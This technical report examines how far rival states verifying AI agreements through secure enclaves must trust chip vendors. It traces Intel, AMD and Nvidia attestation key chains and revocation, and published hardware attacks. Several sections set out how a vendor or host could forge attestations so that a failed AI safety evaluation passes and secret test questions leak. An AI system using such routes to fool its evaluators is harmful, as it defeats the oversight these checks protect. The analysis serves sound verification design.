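# Trusting chip vendors when rival states verify AI agreements

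## What a chip vendor vouches for in a check between rival states

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor designed to hide code and data from the machine's owner and prevent the owner from altering them. Cloud companies rent enclaves to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. Researchers who study how states might verify AI agreements have proposed a harder use, in which one state would test another's AI models inside an enclave without either revealing its secrets. Every enclave depends on secret keys and on firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip), and the chip's vendor has some control over both. For most AI hardware, the vendor is an American company such as Nvidia, Intel or AMD, though Huawei has also built or announced enclave features for its AI chips. A state that relies on an enclave therefore has to trust the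 vendor, and is exposed to whatever the vendor's government can make the vendor do.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give an example of a rule that states might want to check, which would require developers to test, before deploying a frontier model at scale, how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. Besides enclaves, they consider monitoring devices outside the chips, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping a cluster's network traffic instead.

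Suppose the United States and China have agreed to such a rule, and China wants to test an American laboratory's model. The Chinese evaluators want to keep their questions secret, because a laboratory that knew them could train the model to give acceptable answers. The laboratory wants to keep the model's weights secret, because these are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. So the two sides agree to run the test inside an enclave on a server with an Intel CPU and Nvidia GPUs, in an American cloud company's data centre.

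In this example, the United States is the inspected state and China is the inspecting state (much of the literature calls them the Prover and the Verifier). The cloud company is the host, the party that physically holds the machine. The United States is also the home state of Intel and Nvidia, the state whose laws they must obey.

### From loading the code to the signed result

The two sides first agree on a program that will load the model, ask it the questions, score the answers and release the score. Both sides can read the code beforehand, and the vendor plays no part yet. Baker and colleagues point out that if the program releases only a pass or a fail, the evaluators have very little room to extract the weights through cleverly chosen questions. If either side wants to hide some of its own code, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Double Blind Evals* that the enclave check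 that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The host then starts the enclave. The Intel CPU generates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. The GPUs start in their own protected mode, and the link between them and the CPU is encrypted. Both sides depend on Intel and Nvidia to have built chips that do all this. They cannot check the lowest layer of firmware themselves, because the vendor keeps its source code closed. Trask and colleagues accept that trusting the CPU vendor at this level is unavoidable.

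The chip next provides an attestation, a signed statement of the firmware and software it is running. Each side sends the machine a random number, and the CPU returns a report containing that number and hashes of the firmware and software. The number shows that the report is fresh, since an old recording would contain a different one. The CPU signs the report with a secret attestation key, which it derives from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip.

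A signature on its own does not tell the Chinese evaluators whether that key sits in a real Intel chip or in an ordinary computer imitating one. For that they need a vendor certificate, which is Intel's own signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia supplies the equivalent for the GPUs. Nobody stands above Intel and Nvidia to vouch for them in turn, so the chain ends there, in what engineers call the root of trust: the component or key that everyone has to trust without proof because every other assurance depends on it. (How vendors create and guard these keys is the subject of the next section.)

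Both sides now compare the hashes with reference values, the published fingerprints of approved firmware and software. For the open-source layers, the Chinese evaluators can build the code themselves and check whether they get the same fingerprint. For the closed firmware, the vendor, Intel, supplies the fingerprint. A match shows that the chip is running the firmware Intel approved, but not what that firmware does.

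Neither side has risked anything up to this point. If the reports check out, the laboratory sends its weights and the evaluators send their questions over encrypted channels that end inside the enclave. Each side relies on the vendors' claim that the keys to those channels exist only inside the enclave. While the test runs, the weights and questions are readable inside the protected hardware, so each side also relies on the vendors' assurance that there is no hidden way to extract them. Finally, the enclave signs the score, which ties it to the agreed program, and shuts down.

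The vendors vouch only that a particular program, running on genuine hardware, produced this score from these inputs. Baker and colleagues treat whether the laboratory has submitted the model it actually deploys as a separate problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose handling it with cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that identify a file's contents without revealing them. The laboratory's data centre would issue the commitments as it trained or ran the model, and the enclave could later confirm that it had received the same weights.

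### Two promises

These steps involve two promises, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the agreed program ran unaltered on the real inputs and produced the reported score. Confidentiality means that neither the weights nor the questions leak.

Integrity and confidentiality can fail separately. If only integrity fails, the questions stay secret, but the Chinese evaluators receive a pass for a model that failed. If only confidentiality fails, the current score is correct, but a laboratory that has seen the questions can train against them, so the next test will produce a meaningless pass with a genuine signature. Leaks are also harder to remedy. The evaluators could in principle repeat a suspicious test on other hardware, but nobody can undo the copying of a file, and the evaluators may never learn that a copy exists.

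The evaluators release their questions only because the attestation report looks right. Anyone who can get a convincing report out of a machine that is not an enclave can therefore read the questions and sign any score they like.

### When the host and the vendor answer to one government

Commercial customers accept their dependence on the vendor because of an argument about incentives. Trask and colleagues claim only that, to break an enclave's guarantees, "a compute provider and a hardware manufacturer would have to collude". The host has the machine but lacks the keys, and the vendor, which made the chip and certifies its keys, has no access to the customer's data. A company that rents an enclave can reasonably think that its cloud provider and Intel have little to gain by colluding against it. Trask and colleagues add that the closed firmware is identical for every user, so a dishonest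 operator can't use it to single out a victim.

This argument is much weaker between rival states. In the running example, the host, Intel and Nvidia all answer to the US government. Two firms will collude only if each expects to benefit, but a government that can give orders to both can make them cooperate anyway. It may also want what the customer fears, such as a look at the Chinese questions. What governments can lawfully order is discussed later. The uniform firmware is also less reassuring here, because it constrains the host, who cannot change it, but not the vendor who writes it.

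Even in ordinary commerce, chip vendors and cloud operators have close ties. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the confidential computing services of Microsoft and Google as essentially joint products of the two.

The assumption also requires that neither party can break the enclave alone, which is doubtful when a state backs the host. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. A host with an intelligence agency's resources might find another and not need the vendor's help.

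Who has reason to worry depends on where the vendor is at home. The table assumes that the vendor's government can secure its help.

| Vendor's home state | Forged result | Stolen weights | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected state (the running example) | The inspecting state fears a false pass | Little added risk: the laboratory is already under the same government | The inspecting state fears that the laboratory will see its test |
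| Inspecting state | The inspected state fears a false failure | The inspected state fears losing its model to its rival | Little added risk: the questions already belong to the same government |
| Third state | Both fear a result that favours the other side | The inspected state fears the third state and anyone it shares with | The inspecting state fears the same |

A forged test failure could delay a rival's model or provide a pretext for leaving the agreement. It would also be hard to rebut, because the laboratory has never seen the questions its model supposedly failed.

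Agreements between great powers normally run in both directions, which makes the position more lopsided than any single row shows. If American evaluators also test Chinese models, and both sets of tests run on American chips, China is the inspecting state in the first row and the inspected state in the second, so every serious fear in those two rows falls on China. If all the servers used Chinese chips, those fears would fall on the United States instead. A vendor from a third state would spread the worry more evenly, but there are few to choose from. Baker and colleagues name four designers that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips (Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore), and only Graphcore, which is British, comes from outside the two rivals.

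The server's location also matters. Baker and colleagues say heavy security measures are most necessary when the inspecting state doesn't trust the hardware's suppliers and the inspected side operates the hardware. From Beijing's point of view, the running example meets both conditions. Moving the server to China would separate the host from the vendor's government, so collusion would require the two rivals to work together. But the American laboratory's weights would then be in a Chinese building, and Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the widely used H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They would run the tests in a neutral data centre that both sides inspect, one of several arrangements discussed near the end of the report.

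### Trials so far

The published trials of enclaves for confidential AI evaluation have all involved partners on good terms. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran an early one in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's questions. The enclave ran on an AMD CPU and an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

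The test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, most of it spent on writing and approval. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestations. The team correctly noted that anyone could run such a service, but that would replace only the checker, and AMD and Nvidia would still vouch for the keys. OpenMined's later account of the work, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect anyone's real secrets.

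In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The tests ran in an enclave that combined an Intel CPU with an Nvidia H100, the same pair of vendors as in the running example. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, brought prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects that included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own secret set, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. This second test is the nearest thing to a precedent for a check between states, because a government body in one country examined a company's model from another, using questions that the company could not see.

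The evaluators still had to trust Google for much of the process. Google owned the model, hosted the machine, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues disclose that some of the code that ran the model stayed closed, because removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Organisations that have contracts with each other and want the same test to succeed can tolerate these gaps. A Chinese inspector would see one American company acting as model owner, host and verifier, while relying on two more American companies.

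Speed and scale are smaller obstacles, at least for a test on one server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which mainly covers the H100, judged enclaves better suited to bounded checks on a single GPU than to full frontier training runs. Newer hardware has raised that limit. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used up to eight of Nvidia's B200 chips in one machine with an Intel CPU, and found that a well-configured enclave slowed running models by about 1 to 3% and training them by 10 to 13%. They did not measure traffic between servers, which a frontier training run would need in enormous quantities, and they assumed, without testing, that the enclave was secure.

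## How vendors create, keep and revoke the keys behind attestation

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip alone could have signed it. Whether the vendor could also have signed it depends on how the vendor made the keys and what it kept afterwards. AMD's specifications are detailed enough to answer much of this question, so its chain of keys is a good place to start, even though the running example uses an Intel CPU.

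### AMD's chain, from the chip upwards

AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, runs AMD's firmware and signs the attestations. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the chip derives its attestation key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from the secret numbers in its fuses (a kind of one-time-programmable memory) and the version numbers of its firmware.

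*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how keys are derived on Milan, the first AMD server family with SEV-SNP. The chip repeatedly applies a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, to a root seed. Each layer of firmware has a version number between 0 and 255, and the chip hashes the seed fewer times for higher versions. It does so 245 times for version 10 of a layer and 244 times for version 11, before a last step that is the same for both. Firmware at version 11 can therefore compute the version 10 key, but a thief who takes the key from version 10 can't sign as version 11. Older AMD chips had one unchanging key, so anyone who extracted it through outdated firmware could forge reports for every version.

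The AMD SEV Key (ASK) signs a certificate for each VCEK, and the AMD Root Key (ARK) signs the ASK's certificate. Each processor family has its own ASK and ARK, except that the Siena family shares Genoa's. The ASK and ARK certificates are valid for 25 years, and VCEK certificates for seven.

AMD keeps the private halves of both company keys on its own key server, according to its *SEV KM API Specification* (2020). AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes that server as a system of hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that use a key without letting their operators copy it. The 2025 document doesn't say where the modules are, how many people must approve a signature, or whether any outsider audits the process.

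### What AMD can recompute

AMD does not say whether it can reproduce the private key of a chip it has sold, but the way it issues certificates implies that it can. A customer who wants a VCEK certificate sends AMD's server the chip's identifier and a set of firmware version numbers, and AMD makes the certificate on the spot. The certificate must contain the public half of the chip's key for those versions. The customer does not send this public key, so AMD must work it out, which seems to require a copy of the chip's seed or something equivalent.

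The only obvious alternative is a list of public keys that AMD drew up before the chip left the factory. On Milan and Genoa chips, the version fields allow about 537 million combinations, so the list would be impractically long. In one document, AMD also invites customers to fetch certificates in advance for firmware it has not yet released, although the error codes given there seem to rule this out.

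AMD offers a second kind of attestation key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), to cloud companies that do not want their customers to be able to identify individual chips. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies one 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud company and processor family. AMD keeps these seeds on its key server. To deliver key material to a machine, AMD encrypts it under a key derived from that chip's secret. This is further evidence that AMD has the secret or something computed from it, because it could not derive the key otherwise.

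*AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), says that a VCEK can be computed only from the fused secrets, which no software can read. That may describe the intended protection against software on the machine, but AMD's key server looks like an exception. The primer also treats VCEKs and VLEKs as equally good evidence of genuine AMD hardware, but a VLEK is less useful to an inspector because its certificate names the cloud company and not the chip. Chinese evaluators who had agreed to a test on one particular server, for example, could not tell from a VLEK certificate whether the report came from that server or another in the company's fleet.

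AMD could cheat without a chip's secret, because it can use the ASK to certify any key it creates. The next section describes what a dishonest keyholder could do with that power.

### Intel's certification key

Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, isolates a single program. Its newer one, TDX, isolates a virtual machine but relies on SGX for its signatures. According to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), the protected virtual machine obtains a report and passes it to a quoting enclave, a small program that runs outside the virtual machine on the same host. The quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key. The Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) signs the attestation key, and Intel's Provisioning Certification Service supplies the PCK's certificate. A single Intel root authority is at the top of the chain for both SGX and TDX.

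The quoting enclave generates the attestation key on the machine, so Intel does not need to see it. But the CPU derives the PCK from a provisioning secret in its fuses. Intel engineers wrote in 2016 that the company generated these secrets in an offline facility and stored all of them because it needed them to recognise its own chips later. They also wrote that Intel tried to keep no copy of a second fused secret, which protects data that an enclave saves to disk.

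A server with several CPUs creates a shared platform secret when it is first set up and sends it to Intel in encrypted form. A field in the PCK certificate records whether Intel has kept the secret. This field is useful, but an inspecting state would have only Intel's word that it is accurate.

### Nvidia's device key

Each Nvidia Hopper GPU has a permanent device identity key embedded in it. Each time the GPU starts, it derives a fresh attestation key from measurements of its hardware and signs the public half with the identity key. According to Schambach and colleagues, the verifier then checks the certificates that lead from the attestation key up to Nvidia and queries an Nvidia server to see whether any of them has been revoked. Next, it reads from the attestation report which driver and firmware the GPU has loaded, downloads Nvidia's reference values for them, and compares each measurement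 with its reference value. Nvidia also runs a service that does the comparison for the customer, as in OpenMined's 2024 trial.

*ENCLAVEX* does not explain whether the identity key is generated inside the GPU or by Nvidia's factory equipment. If each GPU generated its own key and released only the public half, Nvidia would have no copy of the private key for anyone to steal or demand. If the factory injected the key, Nvidia would have held the private half at least briefly. A buyer can't tell which method was used, because the certificate would look the same either way.

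The running example needs both chains, Intel's for the CPU and Nvidia's for the GPUs. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) describe how they link the two chains on a commercial network of rented machines. Their software places the GPU's attestation inside the data the CPU signs, so nobody can pair a good GPU report with a different CPU.

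| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Nvidia Hopper GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that signs the report | VCEK, from the chip's fused secret, or VLEK, from a seed AMD keeps | Attestation key generated by the quoting enclave | Attestation key derived at each start |
| What vouches for that key | A key for the processor family, then the family's root key | The machine's PCK, then Intel's root authority | The device identity key, then Nvidia's own certificates |
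| Could the vendor reproduce a chip's long-term key? | Almost certainly, judging by how it issues certificates | Yes, wherever Intel has kept the provisioning secret | Only if Nvidia generated the key or kept a copy |
| How a verifier identifies the vendor's firmware | Version numbers in the report and certificate | Version numbers, plus a hash of the TDX module | Measurements compared with Nvidia's reference values |
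| How the vendor can withdraw trust | Cancel a family's key, or stop issuing certificates | Revoke a certificate, or mark firmware versions as revoked | Answer "revoked" when a verifier asks |

### The keys that approve firmware

The owner of the firmware signing keys decides what a chip may run, and could change the chip's behaviour without touching the attestation keys used to prove what it is running.

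An AMD server's Secure Processor first runs code from its permanent memory, which checks the signature on a bootloader stored in a flash chip on the motherboard. The bootloader then checks the layers that follow. The host can rewrite the flash chip, but the processor is supposed to reject anything AMD has not signed. The host can also swap the SEV-SNP firmware for another signed version while protected virtual machines are running. AMD intends this, so that cloud companies can install fixes without interrupting customers. Two states that agreed on a firmware version before a test would therefore want a second attestation at the end.

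The signing key lets AMD make some firmware changes that an inspector can't detect. An AMD report identifies the company's firmware by version numbers, not by a fingerprint of its contents. Shen and Qin discuss an alternative in which the contents would feed into the attestation key, so that altered firmware would produce a different key. They note that this would prevent AMD from issuing several releases under one security version number. Under the present design, then, two different signed releases can have the same security version number and lead to the same attestation key. Nvidia's reports are better in this respect because they contain measurements, although Nvidia also writes the list that the verifier compares them with.

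Publishing source code helps somewhat. AMD released the SEV-SNP firmware source for its Genoa processors in August 2023 (*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP*, 2024). Shen and Qin call the release partial and report that an outside researcher soon found flaws in it, including typing errors and missing input checks. The inspecting state would still need assurance that the firmware on the chip matches the published code.

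A signing key can also fail to protect a chip even if it stays secret. In the EntrySign attack, which Shen and Qin summarise, researchers exploited weak cryptography in AMD's check on microcode (the instructions that control how the processor core works), which let them load their own. AMD responded with updates that had higher version numbers, so a verifier could accept only machines with the fix.

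Much less is public about who can use these keys. AMD's VCEK specification describes storing attestation keys in hardware security modules but doesn't cover the keys that sign firmware. An inspecting state would have to ask each vendor who approves firmware signatures and what record each approval leaves, and decide whether to believe the answers.

### Withdrawing trust

Secrets leak and firmware has bugs, so every vendor needs a way to tell verifiers to stop trusting a key. The usual tool is a revocation list, a signed list of cancelled certificates that a verifier checks before accepting a report. AMD publishes one for each processor family, and Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to check it in case AMD has revoked the chip's VCEK.

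AMD's revocation list appears to be less precise than that advice requires. It follows an internet standard that identifies a cancelled certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so the list as specified can't single out one chip. It can cancel the ASK, but that would invalidate the certificates of every chip in the family, and cancelling Genoa's ASK would also affect Siena's chips.

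AMD can act more quietly against an individual machine by no longer issuing certificates for it. Every certificate request contains the chip's identifier and goes to a single worldwide address, according to *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a wiki page from the IETF, the internet standards body. A saved certificate would keep working for up to seven years, but each security update changes the attestation key, and the new key needs a new certificate. A machine that AMD had cut off would therefore be stuck on old firmware, and a careful verifier would eventually reject it for that reason.

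Nvidia can act faster, because the standard check queries its server about revocation each time. Intel can revoke a PCK certificate or declare a firmware version untrustworthy. It also sells a service, Intel Trust Authority, that checks reports for customers. Patidar and colleagues, some of whom work at Intel, describe a network that depends on this service. Each machine's disk stays locked until the service approves the machine's attestation, and the machine must then pass again roughly every 72 minutes to remain eligible for work. Only the network's operator has the access key for the service, so the independent validators who oversee the machines have to send their requests through the operator. If Intel cancelled that key, new machines could not start and running ones would fail their next check.

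States would have no reason to build a verification system this way. They could run their own verifier, such as the general-purpose one in *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), and trusted groups outside the chip companies already write software to check AMD's reports. A state could download the vendor's certificates in advance and check reports offline. This would also keep the vendor from using the identifier in a request to work out which machine was about to be tested.

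A revocation takes effect only if whoever runs the verifier chooses to apply it. In the running example, Chinese evaluators who ran their own verifier could ignore an Intel revocation if they thought it was an excuse to stop the test. The danger to China comes when the roles are reversed, with American inspectors testing a Chinese model on AMD processors in China. If AMD stopped certifying those processors, the American verifier would reject the next report, and China would seem unable to prove its compliance even though nothing in its data centre had changed. More chips from AMD would not help, since AMD could refuse to certify those too.

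The two states could agree to freeze the certificates and revocation lists on the day the agreement takes effect. No vendor could then stop one side's machines from passing attestation, but inspectors would also have to keep trusting hardware after someone had broken its security. Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed in 2026 that an attacker who controls a server from AMD's Milan family could extract its root seed using software alone, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. Requiring newer firmware does not prevent this, so a verifier has to reject the affected processors altogether, and an agreement with frozen lists would need a clause that allows it to do so.

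### Stolen and leaked keys

The best-known key thefts from companies involved keys that are not used for attestation. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates along with their private keys. These certificates identify Windows software, such as graphics drivers, as coming from Nvidia. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. The certificates are not part of the chain that authenticates a GPU's attestation key, so the leak did not let anyone forge an attestation.

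The following year a ransomware group published files stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and the security company Binarly found private keys for Intel Boot Guard among them. Boot Guard makes a computer refuse any startup firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. The keys belonged to MSI, although press reports often described them as Intel's. The leak was still serious because anyone with the keys could sign malicious startup firmware for the affected machines, which have a fingerprint of MSI's key fixed permanently in hardware and can't switch to a new one.

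That leak did not expose attestation keys either. Intel designed SGX and TDX on the assumption that the startup firmware might be malicious, so neither relies on Boot Guard to keep an enclave's secrets. Shen and Qin say that most motherboard makers never configure AMD's equivalent, Platform Secure Boot, and that SEV-SNP's guarantees are the same whether it is on or off.

Researchers have come closer to the most important keys by attacking the chips. Besides their own work on Milan, Shen and Qin cite TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers recovered the PCK of an Intel machine with TDX. The attack required physical access to the server, which a host routinely has. A key taken this way compromises one machine, whereas a stolen ASK would compromise a whole processor family. Intel could revoke the affected machine's certificate if it found out, but a host that meant to cheat an inspector would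 have reason to hide the theft.

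## How a vendor could make a false attestation look genuine

A vendor could forge an attestation using the keys it already has to certify chips and approve firmware. It may also have copies of the secrets inside the chips. An intruder who has taken over the vendor's systems might misuse these keys and secrets, or the vendor's home state might order it to do so (a later section covers such orders). The inspecting state would see the same evidence in both cases.

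The vendor could certify a key that is not in a real chip, sign firmware that misreports what the chip is running, publish false reference values, or use a copy of a real chip's secret. Vendors do not publish how many of their staff can use each key, so any estimate of how many employees would know about a false attestation is a guess based on the work involved.

### Certifying a key that is not in a chip

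An attestation key is a number that anyone can generate on a laptop. Intel could generate one, sign a vendor certificate for it, and give the key to the host. The host could then run an ordinary program that imitates an enclave and use the key to sign any report.

Within the company, only the people who operate the certificate system would have to know, perhaps two to five of them. An intelligence agency could write the imitation. The company may also certify devices at several sites. In a passage on network switches, Nvidia's guide to device attestation describes signing authorities at each manufacturing facility that certify devices directly. If Nvidia certifies GPUs in the same way, someone who controlled one factory's authority could certify a false key without involving headquarters.

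The inspecting state would see a normal certificate chain and the expected fingerprints, but the host could read everything the evaluators sent and sign any score, so confidentiality and integrity would both fail. The fake enclave would have to be in place before the secrets arrive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could add a fake enclave to a network, possibly without detection, but could not necessarily decrypt the contents of a genuine enclave that is already running.

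### Signing firmware that misreports what it runs

The vendor could instead corrupt a real chip by writing firmware that lets the host read the enclave's memory or change its results, but still reports the version numbers and fingerprints of the approved release. The vendor would sign this firmware and the host would install it. The chip would accept it because the signature is valid.

Attestation is a poor defence because the firmware takes part in measuring itself. Baker and colleagues compare the problem to a malicious compiler that hides its own tampering, and expect attestation to catch only less sophisticated attempts. Forgery is even easier on AMD's chips because the reports identify AMD's firmware only by version number.

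The firmware would probably take a dozen or more employees, more than a false certificate, because someone has to write it, test it on real machines and get it through the signing process. Managers could hide its purpose from some of them by calling it a debugging tool. The inspecting state would again see nothing unusual, and both promises would fail. But the host would have a vendor-signed file that does something the vendor says its firmware never does. Anyone who copied that file and worked out its function would have lasting proof. A false certificate is much weaker evidence, because it looks like every other certificate.

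### Publishing false reference values

A vendor could also let the chip report truthfully and change the reference values, the list that inspectors compare the report with. For example, it might list an old firmware release as approved even though it has a flaw that the host knows how to exploit. Nobody would have to write new firmware, and perhaps two or three people who maintain the list would know. According to Nvidia's documentation, one certificate service covers both its devices and the signatures on its reference values, so an intruder there might be able to forge both.

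The inspecting state would see a match. A flaw that lets the host read memory breaks confidentiality by exposing the questions, while one that lets it write to memory can break integrity by changing the score. A single flaw could do both. The vendor's main risk is that other customers, who download the same list, may notice the bad entry. It could avoid this by sending the list with that entry only to the inspecting state.

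### Using a copy of a chip's own secret

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) treats the vendor's knowledge of either the attestation key or the secret behind it as a general feature of attestation. AMD can almost certainly recompute its chips' keys, as the previous section explained, and Intel has stored provisioning secrets. Either company could give the host one server's secret, and the host could then run an imitation that signs as that server.

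Forging an attestation with stored secrets would probably leave the least evidence. The vendor issues no new firmware or suspicious certificate, and one or two employees with access to the secrets could do it. The evaluators might recognise the certificate from an earlier, honest test. Integrity and confidentiality would both fail, as they do with a false certificate.

A vendor can promise that it kept no copy of the secrets it fuses into its chips, but outsiders have trouble checking. One customer could not validate this for the fused secret that protects saved SGX data. Intel answered in a support article that it removes all traces of the secret from its systems after burning it into the chip. Nvidia says that it fuses a signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture and that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. That assurance does not mention the factory equipment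 that fuses the key.

### A forged pass in the running example

Suppose the US government has secretly made Intel certify a false key and wants the laboratory's model to pass the Chinese test. The two states have agreed that a model fails if it gives useful help on more than 5 of 100 dangerous questions. The American cloud company runs the imitation enclave on an ordinary server with genuine Nvidia GPUs attached.

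The Chinese evaluators send their random number. The imitation builds a report that contains this number, the approved firmware versions, the fingerprint of the agreed program and a public key for the encrypted channel. It then signs the report, and the evaluators check it.

| Check | Why the forged report passes |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the certified key | The host has the secret half of that key |
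| The certificates lead up to Intel's root authority | Intel signed the false certificate |
| The certificate is not on Intel's revocation list | Intel decides what goes on the list |
| The report contains the evaluators' random number | The imitation received the number and copied it in |
| Firmware and software match the reference values | The imitation copied the published values |
| The GPUs' reports are valid | The GPUs are genuine |

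The evaluators are satisfied and send their 100 questions. The imitation decrypts them, and the host keeps a copy. The model gives useful help on 40 of them, but the imitation signs a passing result, and that signature is also valid. The laboratory can now train its next model against the questions.

Nvidia would not have to know about this fraud. The evaluators' channel ends in what they believe is the CPU's enclave, which forwards the data to the GPUs, so whoever controls the imitation enclave sees everything first. A false Nvidia certificate would likewise lead a genuine Intel enclave to send the weights and questions to a fake GPU and accept whatever answers came back. Using two vendors therefore gives the evaluators no cross-check, because the US government needs help from only one of them.

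### Why mathematics gives no defence

A signature scheme uses a secret key and a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature on a message was made with the secret key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A valid signature shows that the signer wrote the message, according to the glossary in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but it doesn't show whether the message is true.

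In the example, the evaluators can verify that Intel's key signed the statement "*p* belongs to a genuine chip", and that a holder of *s* signed the statement "the agreed program returned a pass". To conclude that the program did return a pass, they must also trust that Intel's statement is true, that no copy of *s* exists outside the chip, and that the chip's design and firmware are sound. The evaluators can't check this from the signed messages, because it depends on how Intel and its factories behaved. An analyst couldn't detect a false certificate by examining it, because Intel makes it with the same algorithm and key as a real one. Longer keys and newer algorithms make forgery harder for outsiders but don't hinder the vendor.

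Designers of attestation software usually assume that the hardware's attestations can be trusted. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues explicitly assume, for their verifier, that nobody can make an enclave sign false claims and that the system that certifies the hardware is secure. Between rival states, those assumptions are in dispute.

### What one root secret allowed on AMD's Milan chips

The clearest public demonstration of what someone can do with a chip's root secret came from outside the industry, in Shen and Qin's 2026 attack on AMD's Milan processors (described in the previous section). With the root seed, they could forge a report for any firmware version, and AMD's own server would supply the matching certificate.

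Shen and Qin reported the seed extraction to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because an attacker would first have to exploit another flaw, which built on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. The attack does depend on the earlier flaw, but an inspecting state has to assume that the attacker is the host, which has full control of the server and plenty of time. Asad and colleagues note that AMD had patched the flaw at the start of the chain, but a report that lists patched firmware proves nothing if the signer has the seed.

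The two researchers needed a chain of vulnerabilities to get this power over the machines they attacked. A vendor that keeps the seeds, or can recompute them, has the same power over every chip it has sold, including generations with no known flaws.

### Which countermeasures close which route

Engineers have proposed several ways to limit what a single keyholder can do, mostly with commercial customers in mind. The table shows how they would apply to verification between rival states.

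| | False certificate | Misreporting firmware | False reference values | Copied chip secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Makes it public, but someone must recognise it as false | Little effect unless chips refuse unlogged firmware | Stops the vendor from giving one inspector a special list | No effect |
| Reproducible builds | No effect | Little effect | Closes it if inspectors can read the source code | No effect |
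| Split signing keys | Closes it if the co-signers see the chip | Closes it if chips accept only jointly signed firmware | Closes it if the list needs every signature | No effect |
| Physical inventory | Closes it if inspectors record each chip's key | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Public logs come from the web, where browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch for the identity of sites. Under certificate transparency, the authorities' certificates go into a public record that allows additions but no deletions. *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) describes the aim as keeping authorities from issuing bad certificates "without getting caught". The same idea works for software. In the design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), users' devices can refuse to send data to a server program unless they receive proof that its approval is in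 a public log run by an independent non-profit. Outsiders who watch the log can then list every program the devices might ever accept.

An inspecting state could reject any chip certificate, firmware release or reference value that was missing from a log. Both states would want their own copies of the log, so that the vendor's government could not have the log's operator show them different versions. This would work well for reference values, because China would see the same list as every other customer.

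A log would work less well for certificates. When a web authority issues a false certificate for a bank, the bank can search the log and find a certificate it never requested. In the running example, the chip's owner is the host, which is part of the fraud and would not complain. To everyone else, a false certificate for an invented chip would look like the certificate for one more server among millions. A log would at least expose two certificates with different keys for the same chip and firmware version, so a careful forger would have to use a chip identifier that had no other certificate.

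Firmware that misreports its fingerprint can stay out of the log, because it reports the fingerprint of a release that is already logged. To prevent this, the chip would have to reject any firmware without proof of logging, but the vendor would have written the code for that check.

Reproducible builds let the evaluators check the fingerprints of open-source layers themselves. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. This would be a good defence against false reference values if vendors published the source code of their lowest firmware, but they mostly do not. Chinese engineers would also have to read the code, because a rebuild reproduces any deliberate flaw in the source. Even then, they would know only that the approved firmware is sound. The chip could secretly run something else and report the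 approved fingerprint, which would still match the rebuild.

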